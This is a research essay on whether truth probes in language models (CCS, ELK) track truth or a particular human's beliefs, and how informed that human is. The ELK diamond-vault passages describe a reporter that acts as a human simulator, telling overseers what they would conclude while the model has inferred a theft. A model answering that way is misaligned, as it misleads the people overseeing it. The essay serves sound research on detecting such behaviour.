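# Which human's beliefs a truth-like feature in a language model tracks, and how informed that human is

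## Why "what a human would say" names many candidates

A large language model converts a sentence into long lists of numbers, called internal activations, and uses them to compute which text is likely to come next. These activations encode properties of the sentence, called features, such as its language or how friendly its tone is. Many features correspond to directions in the space of activations. For example, moving along one direction takes a text from hostile to friendly. Researchers read a feature with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations.

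Since 2022, researchers have put considerable work into finding a feature that marks statements as true, because a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it has computed. A model trained to imitate human text picks up human misconceptions, and a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors its raters fail to notice. A probe for truth would avoid relying on the answers. But a feature that tracks what people believe also helps a model predict what they write, and on most questions it gives the same output as a feature for truth. Anyone who finds an apparent truth feature therefore has to ask whether it tracks some human's beliefs instead, and if so, whose.

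### A search that uses only consistency

The best-known attempt is contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues designed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations, using a probe trained without any labelled answers. They write each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One text in this contrast pair is true and the other is false, but the method does not require knowing which. After the model processes both texts, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the last word.

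Write x⁺ for the "Yes" text, x⁻ for the "No" text, and p for the probe's output, a number between 0 and 1. For each pair, training minimizes

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. It would also be zero for a probe that assigned 0.5 to every statement, so the other term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

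This worked better than many people expected. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the models directly (with their answers balanced evenly between the two options) and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put a string of wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS held at about 83%. So the probe was picking up something other than the model's output. (A string of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the wrong answers may not have done the damage.)

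The search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading scored higher on the test questions, though they describe a way to settle it in principle without labels.

The larger gap is that neither term of the formula involves truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can therefore be optimal while tracking any yes-no property h of questions. The probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. These probabilities add up to one and one of them is zero, so both terms are zero. The proof shows that such probes exist, but it does not show that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them.

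Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random to film reviews. They ran the reviews through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained CCS probes as before. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was favourable. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may merely register whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's line matches the one at the end of the text. That explanation fits less well with another of their experiments, in which Alice never states a view on the item in question. The prompt only shows her misclassifying texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave her wrong answer about companies while doing relatively well on everything else.

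A consistency search finds a truth-like feature, meaning one that behaves like truth under the checks the search applies. A person's beliefs also pass the negation check, since someone who accepts a statement normally rejects its negation. CCS itself is now mostly of historical interest. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that its accuracy on several datasets varies with the random start, and they reformulated it to remove that defect. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found no label-free technique that reliably picks out truth when another feature is more salient.

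### A short list and a few bits

In December 2022, Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, sketched how its search might serve as one step in a longer procedure for isolating truth. He never claimed that the search alone would be enough. He thought a future model more knowledgeable than people would probably have one feature for its own beliefs, another for "what a human would say", and perhaps a few more. He expected the list to be short because most conceivable opinions would be of little use to a model. On a random question, it may help the model to represent whether an answer is right and whether a human would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt mentions him.

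If there are only a few candidate features, one can list them by searching repeatedly, each time for a feature that passes the checks but is uncorrelated with those already found, until nothing new turns up. One of them should be the model's own belief. This assumes that a superhuman model would represent whether a statement is true, which Burns considered roughly 75 to 80 percent likely. Most of that probability came from cases where the model might need suitable prompting or a change in training.

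Picking the right feature from a short list takes little information. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and k bits can single out one item among 2ᵏ. Burns expected one to three bits to remain, which means two to eight features, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 features, would make little difference. If only two features remained, he proposed looking at questions no human can answer, where the human feature should stay near "I don't know". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list of candidates is short.

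Even if Burns is right about the length of the list, the entry "what a human would say" doesn't specify whose beliefs it means. For example, many patients would call the statement "Antibiotics cure colds" true, and nearly all doctors would call it false. The author of a given web page might think either, and so might the community the page is written for. Any of these could be the "human" in the phrase, and a feature that tracks the patient's beliefs is different from one that tracks the doctor's, even though the two agree on almost everything else.

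The human could also be a fictional character that the model is playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. They ran eight published truthfulness probes on the responses. Many failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. These failures make it an open question whose beliefs the probes already in use are tracking, though they don't prove that the probes were tracking the character's beliefs all along.

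A candidate is a hypothesis about what a truth-like feature tracks. It has to specify both the person and how informed they are, that is, what evidence, training, tools and thinking time they have. For example, the same doctor may give one diagnosis on hearing the symptoms and another after the blood test. Four kinds of person at four levels of information make sixteen candidates, and telling them apart takes four bits. This counts possible descriptions, while Burns's count is of the features themselves. Even if a model held exactly two truth-like features, as Burns hoped, someone looking at them could still have sixteen descriptions that might fit either one.

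### The diamond in the vault

A thought experiment from a year before CCS shows most clearly how much it matters what the human sees. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a model that takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Humans look at the predicted footage and approve the plans that seem to end well.

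Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the footage still looks perfect. The model predicted that footage correctly, which it could hardly have done without representing the swap somewhere in its internal computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra component that uses the model's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Humans train the reporter on easy cases, where they are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

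They describe two reporters that this training could produce. In both cases, they assume that the model and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which others.

The direct translator converts the values the model has inferred into human concepts. For example, if the model keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates, checks which human category they fall under, and answers "inside the vault" or "out of the country". The human simulator uses almost none of those values. It works out what a human would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, and reports that conclusion.

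If the labels are all correct, the translator and the simulator give the same answers on the training cases and so get the same training score. If the labellers make any mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. The two differ on the undetectable theft, where the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone and the simulator's is that it is safe.

The argument also applies to cases without a vault or a human judge. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a model that learns to classify computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict rather than whether the code is correct, and the difference will show only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. They call a model that predicts the verdict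 an evaluation simulator, because the verdict could equally come from an automated test. They also prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if the training feedback contains no errors.

As with reporters, a feature that gives the answer a specified human would give is a simulator of that human, and its answers depend on which human is specified. In the vault, the original simulator copies an observer who watches the footage and reads the action list. Christiano and colleagues then imagine that a person operates the vault and tries to fool the observer. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits number 9. The observer happens to check for numbers 12, 90 and 17, sees no sign of them and concludes that all is well. The two are equally intelligent and have the same footage, but a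 simulator of the operator would report the tampering and a simulator of the observer would miss it. The report then considers even better-informed simulators.

### Three answers to one question

The direct translator reports what the model believes, and the model can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues formally define an answer as truthful if it matches the variable's actual value, and as honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own picture of the world, given what the agent observes. In suitable environments, the two coincide for an agent that is capable enough and well enough placed to work out the answer. Otherwise, they can differ.

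*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers a modest, measurable sense in which a language model might have beliefs. It fits a single hidden probability to many of a model's responses about the same case, then measures how well that probability predicts the responses. For the best models, the probability a model states when asked recovers over 90% of the fitted probability's predictive performance. For weak models, the stated probability is a much poorer summary of the responses, and the fitted probability is itself less closely tied to the model's behavior.

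On some tasks, a model's best estimate is also more accurate than people's. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task chosen because models far outperform humans at it. Five annotators reached 60% accuracy on it, while the model reached 80% with a method that used no human labels.

Suppose the thief in the vault example has handed the diamond to a courier, who has already crossed the border. The model has inferred the theft but not the handover, so it believes the diamond is in the thief's bag. The observer is looking at a good fake and believes the diamond is on the pedestal. The actual location and the two believed locations are therefore all different. The values for the single statement "The diamond is in the thief's bag" also differ. Its truth value is 0, while the model might give it a probability of 0.9 and the observer perhaps 0.02.

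If those numbers are rounded to true or false, the observer's belief becomes false and the model's becomes true. The statement is in fact false, but the observer's reason for rejecting it has nothing to do with the facts. A correct label would therefore count in favour of the observer's belief and against the model's, although the model's is far better informed about what happened. With only two possible answers, a single statement cannot separate three candidates. Separating them requires a second statement, such as "The diamond is in the vault", which is true according to the observer's belief and false according to the model's.

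Someone who has run a consistency search has a handful of unlabeled directions. For each one, they need to work out whose beliefs it may track and what information that person has, then find statements with known answers that rule out some of the possibilities. In the vault example, a direction that marks the bag statement true and the vault statement false is a poor match for both the truth and the observer's beliefs. A direction that marks both statements false fits the truth, but it fits equally well the beliefs of a customs officer who has just found the diamond in the courier's luggage.

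## Specifying each candidate: whose beliefs, with what information

A candidate specifies a person and their information, so we can write it as a function f(h, i, q), the probability that human h, with information and thinking time i, gives to statement q. In the vault example, f(observer, footage and action list, "The diamond is in the thief's bag") was 0.02. Truth depends only on the statement, and its value is either 1 or 0.

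The information i has to cover the person's ability to judge as well as the evidence they see. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish two reasons why a person rating an AI's behaviour might misjudge it. The rater may not see everything. In an early experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was gripping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. The rater may also be unable to judge what they see, as with a mathematical proof that is too hard to check. Lang and Forré therefore use one function for how strongly a property is present and another for how strongly the person believes it is present, given what they observed. They use the belief function to interpret ratings, but it plays the same role as f.

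A language model has no direct access to anyone's beliefs, so a feature that tracks f can only be the model's estimate of f. That estimate may be wrong about what the person believes, even on questions where the person's belief is correct.

### Filling in the five candidates

To specify what the typical reader believes, one has to fix the population, the wording of the question and the time allowed to answer. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, cites a survey in which 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two biggest areas of the federal budget and only 14% named Social Security, which is one of them. A survey of budget analysts, or of Americans with ten minutes and a search engine, would have produced different results.

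Wording can matter just as much. In another survey Caplan uses, 47% of non-economists called "too many immigrants" a major reason why the economy was not doing better, so the typical respondent narrowly rejects the statement "Too many immigrants is a major reason". Without the word "major", everyone who chose "minor reason" would also count as agreeing, and a majority could easily agree.

"Typical" is ambiguous too. If half the population is certain a statement is true and half is certain it is false, the average probability is 0.5, although nobody is unsure. A feature that tracks the average should be near 0.5 on that statement, while one that tracks an individual reader should be near 0 or 1.

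The relevant expert differs by field, for example a virologist for polio and a film historian for *Spartacus*. So h depends on q, and someone has to decide who counts as an expert. Caplan looks for people who are "unusually likely to know the right answer". That suits his purpose, which is to grade the public, but it is awkward here. If an expert is by definition whoever gets the answer right, no question could separate the expert from the truth. It is safer to define experts by something other than their answers, such as a medical licence or a professorship in economics. Even then, people can disagree about who the expert is, since for a statement about folk remedies it could be a doctor or a local healer.

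When the candidate is the text's author, h depends on which text contains the statement. The author's information is whatever they knew when they wrote it, which can include things no one else knows, such as whether an anecdote is invented. A news report that quotes a politician contains two people's views, so specifying this candidate requires choosing one of them. It also requires choosing between what the author believes and what the author asserts. An advertiser may think a product is useless and write that it works. The assertion predicts the advertisement's next sentence better than the belief does, so training on text should reward a model more directly for representing the assertion.

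Researchers often test probes on lists of standalone statements, half of which they have deliberately made false. The researcher who writes a false statement knows it is false, so the author's beliefs match the labels perfectly. Distinguishing a feature that tracks the author's beliefs from one that tracks the truth requires texts whose authors are mistaken.

A community consensus requires a membership list and a rule for turning many opinions into one. Both choices can change the answer.

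The idealized human is the most flexible candidate, and so the easiest to leave vague. A specification needs to state how much time and memory the person has, and what evidence and tools. One formal version, called HCH, lets a person consult simulated copies of themselves. It also matters whether the person's values may change. *As We Like It* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, 2023) gives the example of someone who cares about the environment but picks the more harmful of two policies because they have confused them. If we correct the mistake and hold the person's values fixed, it is clear which policy they prefer. After a thousand years of reflection, however, they might no longer care about the environment. That would make little difference to whether they believe "Polio is contagious", but it could determine whether they believe "This policy is better".

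Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen also discuss an objection that bears on i. Voters in a campaign may have plenty of information available but not absorb it, perhaps because they distrust the source. An idealized human with every book ever written could have the same problem. The specification should therefore include what the person has absorbed, since the information available to them doesn't determine what they believe.

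### Why the candidates don't form a ladder

One candidate is at least as informed as another if it has all the other's evidence, training, tools and time. This is only a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked, so the candidates can't all be placed in a single ranking from the typical reader, as the least informed, to the idealized human, as the most.

A doctor who has seen the blood test ranks above the same doctor without it. But the author of a 2019 memoir and someone who reads it in 2026 can't be ranked this way, because the author knows whether the conversations in the book took place and the reader knows what has happened since. A virologist and a tax lawyer can't be ranked either, because each is a layperson in the other's field.

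Even the idealized human is better informed than everyone else only if the specification includes everyone's evidence. With unlimited time in a library, they still couldn't find out whether a memoirist made up a conversation that nobody else heard.

Better-informed candidates don't always give better answers, either. More evidence should make a good reasoner more accurate on average, but a particular piece of evidence can mislead, as knowledge of the theft misled the model about the thief's bag. So the number of questions a candidate gets right doesn't determine its place in the order.

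Because the candidates are only partially ordered by how informed they are, a tester has to vary the kind of question as well as its difficulty. The test needs some questions that the author can answer and the reader can't, and some that the reader can answer and the author can't. If the candidates formed a single ranking, the tester could just ask harder and harder questions and see when the feature started to make errors.

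### When a majority contradicts itself

The obvious rule for finding a community's view is to take a majority vote on each statement. This can produce a set of beliefs that no sane person could hold. Suppose three doctors discuss a patient:

| | The infection is bacterial | If it is bacterial, antibiotics will help | Antibiotics will help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
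| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each doctor's beliefs are consistent. Ben thinks the bacteria are resistant to the drugs, and Chloe thinks the infection is viral. Yet most of the doctors think the infection is bacterial, most think antibiotics will help if it is, and most think antibiotics won't help. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

A different voting rule can avoid the contradiction, but it has a drawback. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss their earlier proof that no rule can always produce consistent collective judgments while meeting a few modest conditions, which are roughly that it accepts any consistent individual opinions, treats all people alike and treats all statements alike. One alternative is to vote only on the first two statements and deduce the third. The doctors would then collectively hold that antibiotics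 will help, even though two of the three deny it.

The dilemma matters for a consistency search such as CCS, which compares each statement only with its negation. With an odd number of voters and no abstentions, a majority that accepts a statement always rejects its negation, so a feature that tracks the majority would pass this comparison. It could still fail a check on three linked statements. That failure would count against the majority candidate, and a tester could detect it without knowing whether the patient has a bacterial infection.

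The failure disappears if the consensus is the average probability. If each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, the three averages are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The laws of probability require the probability of the conclusion to be at least the sum of the other two minus one, which is 1/3. Averages of coherent probabilities are always coherent, and only rounding them to yes or no creates the contradiction. The averages and the rounded answers are therefore different candidates, even though they come from the same three doctors.

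### Finding a group's answers without an answer key

An anthropologist in an unfamiliar place doesn't know the group's answers or which informants to rely on. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in *Culture as Consensus* (1986), estimates both from the informants' answers alone. It assumes that people who know the answers agree with each other, while people who are guessing agree only by chance.

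Suppose an informant knows the answer to a fraction D of the questions, called their competence, and guesses the rest at random among L options. Two informants with competences D₁ and D₂ then give the same answer to a question with probability

D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

The left-hand term covers questions that both informants know, and the other term covers agreement by luck. If the observed share of agreement is M, then D₁D₂ is approximately (LM − 1)/(L − 1). Each pair of informants gives one such equation, so three informants are enough to solve for their three competences.

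Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-false general-knowledge questions. For three of the students, A, B and C, the products were 0.35 for A and B, 0.25 for A and C, and 0.70 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's competence, 0.125, so A's competence is about 0.35. Marking A's paper against the real answers and correcting for guesses gives the same figure. The estimate for B is less accurate, at 0.99 against 0.80 from the marked paper. With all 41 students, the errors were smaller, and the estimated competences had a correlation of 0.93 with those from the marked papers.

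The group's answer to each question then comes from a vote that gives more weight to competent informants. For example, someone with a competence of 0.8 gets 90% of true-false questions right, including lucky guesses, and someone with 0.2 gets 60%. If both answer "true", the probability that "true" is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.93. If they disagree, the more competent informant's answer has a 0.86 probability of being correct. With four students, two of them rather poor informants, the method recovered 37 of the 40 answers, and with all 41 students, it recovered 39.

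The question the method got wrong asked whether Burton was the last name of the star of *Spartacus*. The star was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students answered "true". The method can't catch a mistake that most people share, because it treats agreement as a sign of knowledge. In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), McCoy and Prelec say the method's overall assumption is that the consensus answer is correct. This is a serious weakness in a method for finding truth, but it does no harm if the goal is to learn what a community believes.

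The theory also assumes that all the informants draw on a single set of shared answers, that they answer independently of one another, and that each is equally competent on every question. When the first assumption fails, the data usually show it. In a town in Guatemala, 24 informants sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. One underlying factor explained 69% of the variation in how much they agreed, and the next explained 8%, as expected if they shared one set of beliefs and differed only in how well they knew it. When 23 informants sorted the same diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, the top two factors explained 23% and 20%. Romney and colleagues concluded that the town had no shared view about this, so the community candidate makes no prediction here.

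The contagion results also show that the method's confidence is about the town's answer, not about whether a disease is actually contagious. The method classified every disease with a confidence above 0.9999, including polio, which 17 of the 24 informants wrongly called non-contagious.

A population can also contain several groups, each with its own consensus. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends cultural consensus theory to such cases. It also uses a neural network's internal representations of items to predict each group's beliefs about items its members were not asked about, which is close to reading a consensus with a probe.

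Language models can misjudge a community's consensus, at least when asked directly. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, prompted ten models to answer the World Values Survey as people from ten countries would, and compared the models' consensus with that of the human respondents. On religious values, the two matched on 80% of items in the more ethnically homogeneous countries and on all items in the more diverse ones. On science and technology, they matched on only 48% and 36% of items, respectively. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study examined only their answers, so a probe might find a more accurate estimate inside the models. But a feature that disagrees with a community's survey answers could still be the model's inaccurate estimate of those answers.

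### Estimating what better-informed people would think

Political scientists have spent decades estimating f for hypothetical, better-informed versions of the members of a real public. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen describe the usual procedure. Researchers give survey respondents a short test of political knowledge and fit a statistical model that predicts each person's vote from their score and demographic traits. They then raise everyone's score to the maximum, keep the demographic traits the same, and use the model to predict the votes again. The difference between the predicted result and the real one is the estimated effect of information.

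In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Bartels applied this approach to six US presidential elections. A person's probability of voting a certain way shifted by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these shifts cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus found that opinion polls can make the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed.

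Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen found a much larger effect for the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In their model, the vote for leaving fell from 51.9% to 41.3%, or to 42.2% when they also held people's party loyalties fixed. They prefer the version that lets party loyalty vary, because learning what the parties stand for might change which party people support.

"Fully informed" here means no more than answering six questions about politics correctly, which 26% of the respondents did. The method also assumes that people who gained knowledge would vote like similar people who already have it. The study adjusts for age, gender, education and income, but people who follow politics may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust officials. If so, the simulation changes h as well as improving i.

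The same procedure would work for a factual question, with the respondent's answer in place of their vote. It would estimate how a better-informed public would divide, but not what any given member would think. Caplan makes a similar point about consumers in *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*. Even if more knowledge would change the average person's purchases, many individuals might not change theirs, and some might change them in the opposite direction.

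Caplan uses experts as the standard for judging public beliefs. In the survey with the immigration question, 1,510 Americans and 250 economists answered the same questions, according to the Mercatus Center. Among the public, 47% called too many immigrants a major reason for the economy's problems, while 80% of the economists said it was no reason at all. Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, found that economists' wealth and job security do not fully explain the gap. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race shrank it only mildly, and adjusting for party and ideology made it slightly larger.

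This rules out some explanations of the gap, but it doesn't show that the economists are right. In *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Political Influence*, Caplan and his co-authors call their assumption a "defeasible presumption" that experts are right when the two groups differ. That presumption is reasonable in economics, but anyone who uses it to write labels for a truth-like feature is labeling the experts' answers as true, so the labels can't distinguish truth from expert belief.

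A deliberative poll informs real people instead of using a simulation. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend to discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. The organizers then ask the original questions again. The lab takes the changes in their answers to show what the public would conclude if it had the chance to become more informed and engaged.

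For that to hold, the briefing materials have to be balanced, the people who turn up have to resemble those who don't, and the changes in opinion have to come from what people learned, not from pressure within the groups. Opinions may also shift because of the news, which a control group helps to account for. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the lab's October 2025 poll on AI regulation, which compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67, respectively.

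Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both approaches to the same respondents and got broadly similar estimates. Most shifts in collective opinion were modest, though a significant minority were substantial. The agreement is some evidence that both methods measure what they are supposed to, but only for small increases in information. A perfect quiz score or a weekend with experts is weak evidence of what someone would conclude with unlimited time, so the idealized human is still the only candidate whose answers nobody has measured.

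### Eight statements and six sets of answers

Suppose the typical reader is an American adult who answers within a minute and looks nothing up. The expert is a specialist in the statement's subject who can consult reference works. The author is an American doctor whose health column describes a patient she made up. The community is the informants in the Guatemalan town, and its view is whatever most of them believe. The idealized human has unlimited time, memory and paper, and has read everything ever published, but can't interview anyone.

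The entries with figures come from the surveys above, with the students used as a proxy for American adults in general. The other beliefs are assumed for the example.

| Statement | Typical reader | Relevant expert | Text author | Community | Idealized human | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles is contagious. | True | True | True | True (24 of 24) | True | True |
| Polio is contagious. | True | True | True | False (17 of 24) | True | True |
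| Tetanus is contagious. | True | False | False | False (21 of 24) | False | False |
| The star of *Spartacus* was named Burton. | True (most of 41 students) | False | True | No view | False | False |
| Social Security is one of the two biggest areas of the US federal budget. | False (14% named it) | True | False | No view | True | True |
| The patient in the doctor's column exists. | True | Unsure | False | No view | Unsure | False |
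| The 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is even. | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure | No view | Knows the answer | Unknown |
| Julius Caesar died with an even number of hairs on his head. | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure | No view | Unsure | Unknown |

The measles statement doesn't distinguish the candidates, and neither do most statements anyone would think to write down. The polio statement separates the townspeople from the other candidates, and the tetanus statement does the same for the typical American. The townspeople do better than the American on tetanus and worse on polio, so neither ranks above the other. The doctor answers like an expert on all three diseases and like the general public on films and the budget.

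A feature that gives the correct answer to the top five statements fits the expert, the idealized human and the truth equally well. The statement about the invented patient could separate the truth from the other two, since neither of them can tell that she is invented. But that works only if something in the column reveals this to the model. Otherwise the model's best estimate will also be uncertain, and a feature that tracks it will look like one that tracks the expert's beliefs. The statement about *Spartacus* can separate the doctor's beliefs from the truth, but the one about the patient can't, because the doctor also knows the right answer to it.

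Given enough time, the idealized human can work out the digit of π by hand and will agree with the truth about it, but nobody today can supply the label. The number of Caesar's hairs was either even or odd, but no amount of time in a library will reveal which. The idealized human's probability for that statement therefore stays at 0.5, while the truth is 0 or 1, and the statement has no label either.

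## Checking which candidates models represent

A truth-like feature can track someone's beliefs only if the model computes an estimate of those beliefs. A tester can therefore rule out the informants in the Guatemalan town, without writing any questions about diseases, if a model that reads "Polio is contagious" does not encode whether they would believe it.

The evidence that a model represents a candidate's beliefs varies in strength. A model that can answer like a layperson on request can work out the layperson's answer, but it may not do so at any other time. A probe that reads this answer from the model's activations is stronger evidence, though a probe trained on labels can instead detect something correlated with the belief, such as old-fashioned vocabulary. The evidence is stronger still if changing the activations along the probe's direction also changes the model's answers about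 that person.

### Alice, Nora and Noor

A belief that the prompt spells out should be the easiest to find. In the film-review experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the prompt gives Alice's verdict and also calls her an expert whom everyone copies. CCS learned her verdict, and so did two simpler methods that ignore consistency and look only for the main way in which the activations vary or cluster.

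The same thing happened without Alice, when the researchers ended each text with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the texts perfectly by their last word. Such a probe passes the negation check by giving a high value to texts that have "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and a low value to the rest, so the two texts in a pair always get opposite values. A probe that detected only "Banana" would fail the check, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. Subtracting the average of all the "positive" texts doesn't remove the combination, because half of those texts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed". Since the same result can arise without anyone's beliefs, the film-review result with Alice is weak evidence that the model represents her beliefs.

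The experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice is better evidence, but the two simpler methods and about half of the CCS probes still mostly classified companies correctly in it. Alice also gives the final answer in the prompt, so a feature that marks likely continuations would mark her wrong answer even if the model does not represent what she thinks.

Von Klinski and colleagues designed a test that separates belief from output. They told a model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but doesn't have to say so. A truth probe that tracks the character's beliefs will mark 13 as correct. In a second test, worked examples make the wrong answer more likely than the right one, and in a third, only the wrong answer fits a formatting instruction. Each of the eight published probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts that included answers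 that conflicted with an instruction, passed all three.

So a linear direction can separate true from false without following Nora. The model may also have a direction that does follow her, but the researchers didn't look for one. They also kept only questions that the model answers correctly in its default role as a helpful assistant. On those questions, the assistant's view matches the truth, so the new probe could be tracking either.

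Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did look for the character's beliefs. They used short stories like one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor sees this in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and gave it two labels, one for whether Noor believes it and one for whether an all-knowing observer would. Then they trained separate probes for the two labels on each attention head of Mistral-7B, a small language model. (An attention head is a component that moves information between words.)

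Many attention heads encoded the observer's view. Most did no better than chance on the character's view, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy. Some of these heads encoded both views, so a probe could also detect whether the two agreed.

The researchers then changed the activations while the model answered questions about what characters believe. The unmodified Mistral-7B was right in 95% of the stories where the character saw the swap and 33% of those where she didn't. With only two options, 33% is worse than guessing, because the model mostly gave the real contents of the pitcher. Pushing the activations towards "the character believes it, and it is false" raised accuracy from 33% to 66% in the stories where she didn't see the swap, and lowered it from 95% to 85% in the others. Pushing them in a random direction made almost no difference. This is good evidence that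 the model uses these directions to work out what characters believe, although it used them poorly without the intervention.

The observer's feature is more ambiguous because it could track either what is true in the story or what a typical reader would believe about it. An attentive reader knows exactly as much about the milk as the all-knowing observer does, so no statement about the pitcher can distinguish the two. The experiment also doesn't show that a search without labels would find the character's feature, because the probes that found it used labels for the character's beliefs.

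*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds (2025)* extends the result to a model that processes video, reporting that many of its attention heads encode the character's view. However, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* reports that while the representation of the all-knowing view is fairly stable, representations of other people's beliefs change with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording should not matter.

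### The beliefs of a past era

Communities that no longer exist make useful candidates, because historians know a good deal about their mistakes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses 15 historical personas: ten real people, such as Darwin and Thucydides, and five typical figures, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, another language model wrote several kinds of statements, 120 of each. The paper mainly compares false statements that people in the persona's era believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with false statements that they rejected.

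A probe that tracks only truth should treat the two kinds the same, whichever persona the model is playing. The table gives the average change in a truth probe's raw score for Llama 3.3 70B when the researchers only prompted the model to be the persona, and when they had also fine-tuned it on 300 answers in character.

| Kind of statement | True today | Believed in the era | Change with prompt | Change with fine-tuning |
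|---|---|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | No | Yes | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| Era-false | No | No | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| Era-true | Yes | Yes | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Modern-true | Yes | No, not yet known | −1.73 | −1.18 |

All the scores fall, but a prompt's format can shift all of a probe's scores together, so the differences between rows are more informative. Scores for the era's false beliefs fall least. At the later layer that the study uses for its main results, the gap between the two kinds of false statement is 0.86 with the prompt and 0.93 with fine-tuning, and it is positive for every persona.

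The truth probe therefore leans towards what the persona would accept, but it doesn't lean far. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning raised the era's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more intensive form of character training raised them by 0.12. Part of the lean also has little to do with the particular person. When the prompt contained 32 biographical facts in place of a description, the gap was 0.88 for facts about the right persona and 0.67 for facts drawn at random from the other fourteen. (In a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the random facts produced no such gap.)

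The researchers also checked whether the model encodes the era's beliefs separately from the truth. They trained a new probe to tell era-believed statements from era-false ones, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine of −0.003 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The cosine between two random directions would be about as far from 0, or farther. The truth probe gave era-true statements an average score of 0.41, era-false ones −0.97 and era-believed ones −1.10. If it tracked the era's beliefs, it would score era-believed statements well above era-false ones.

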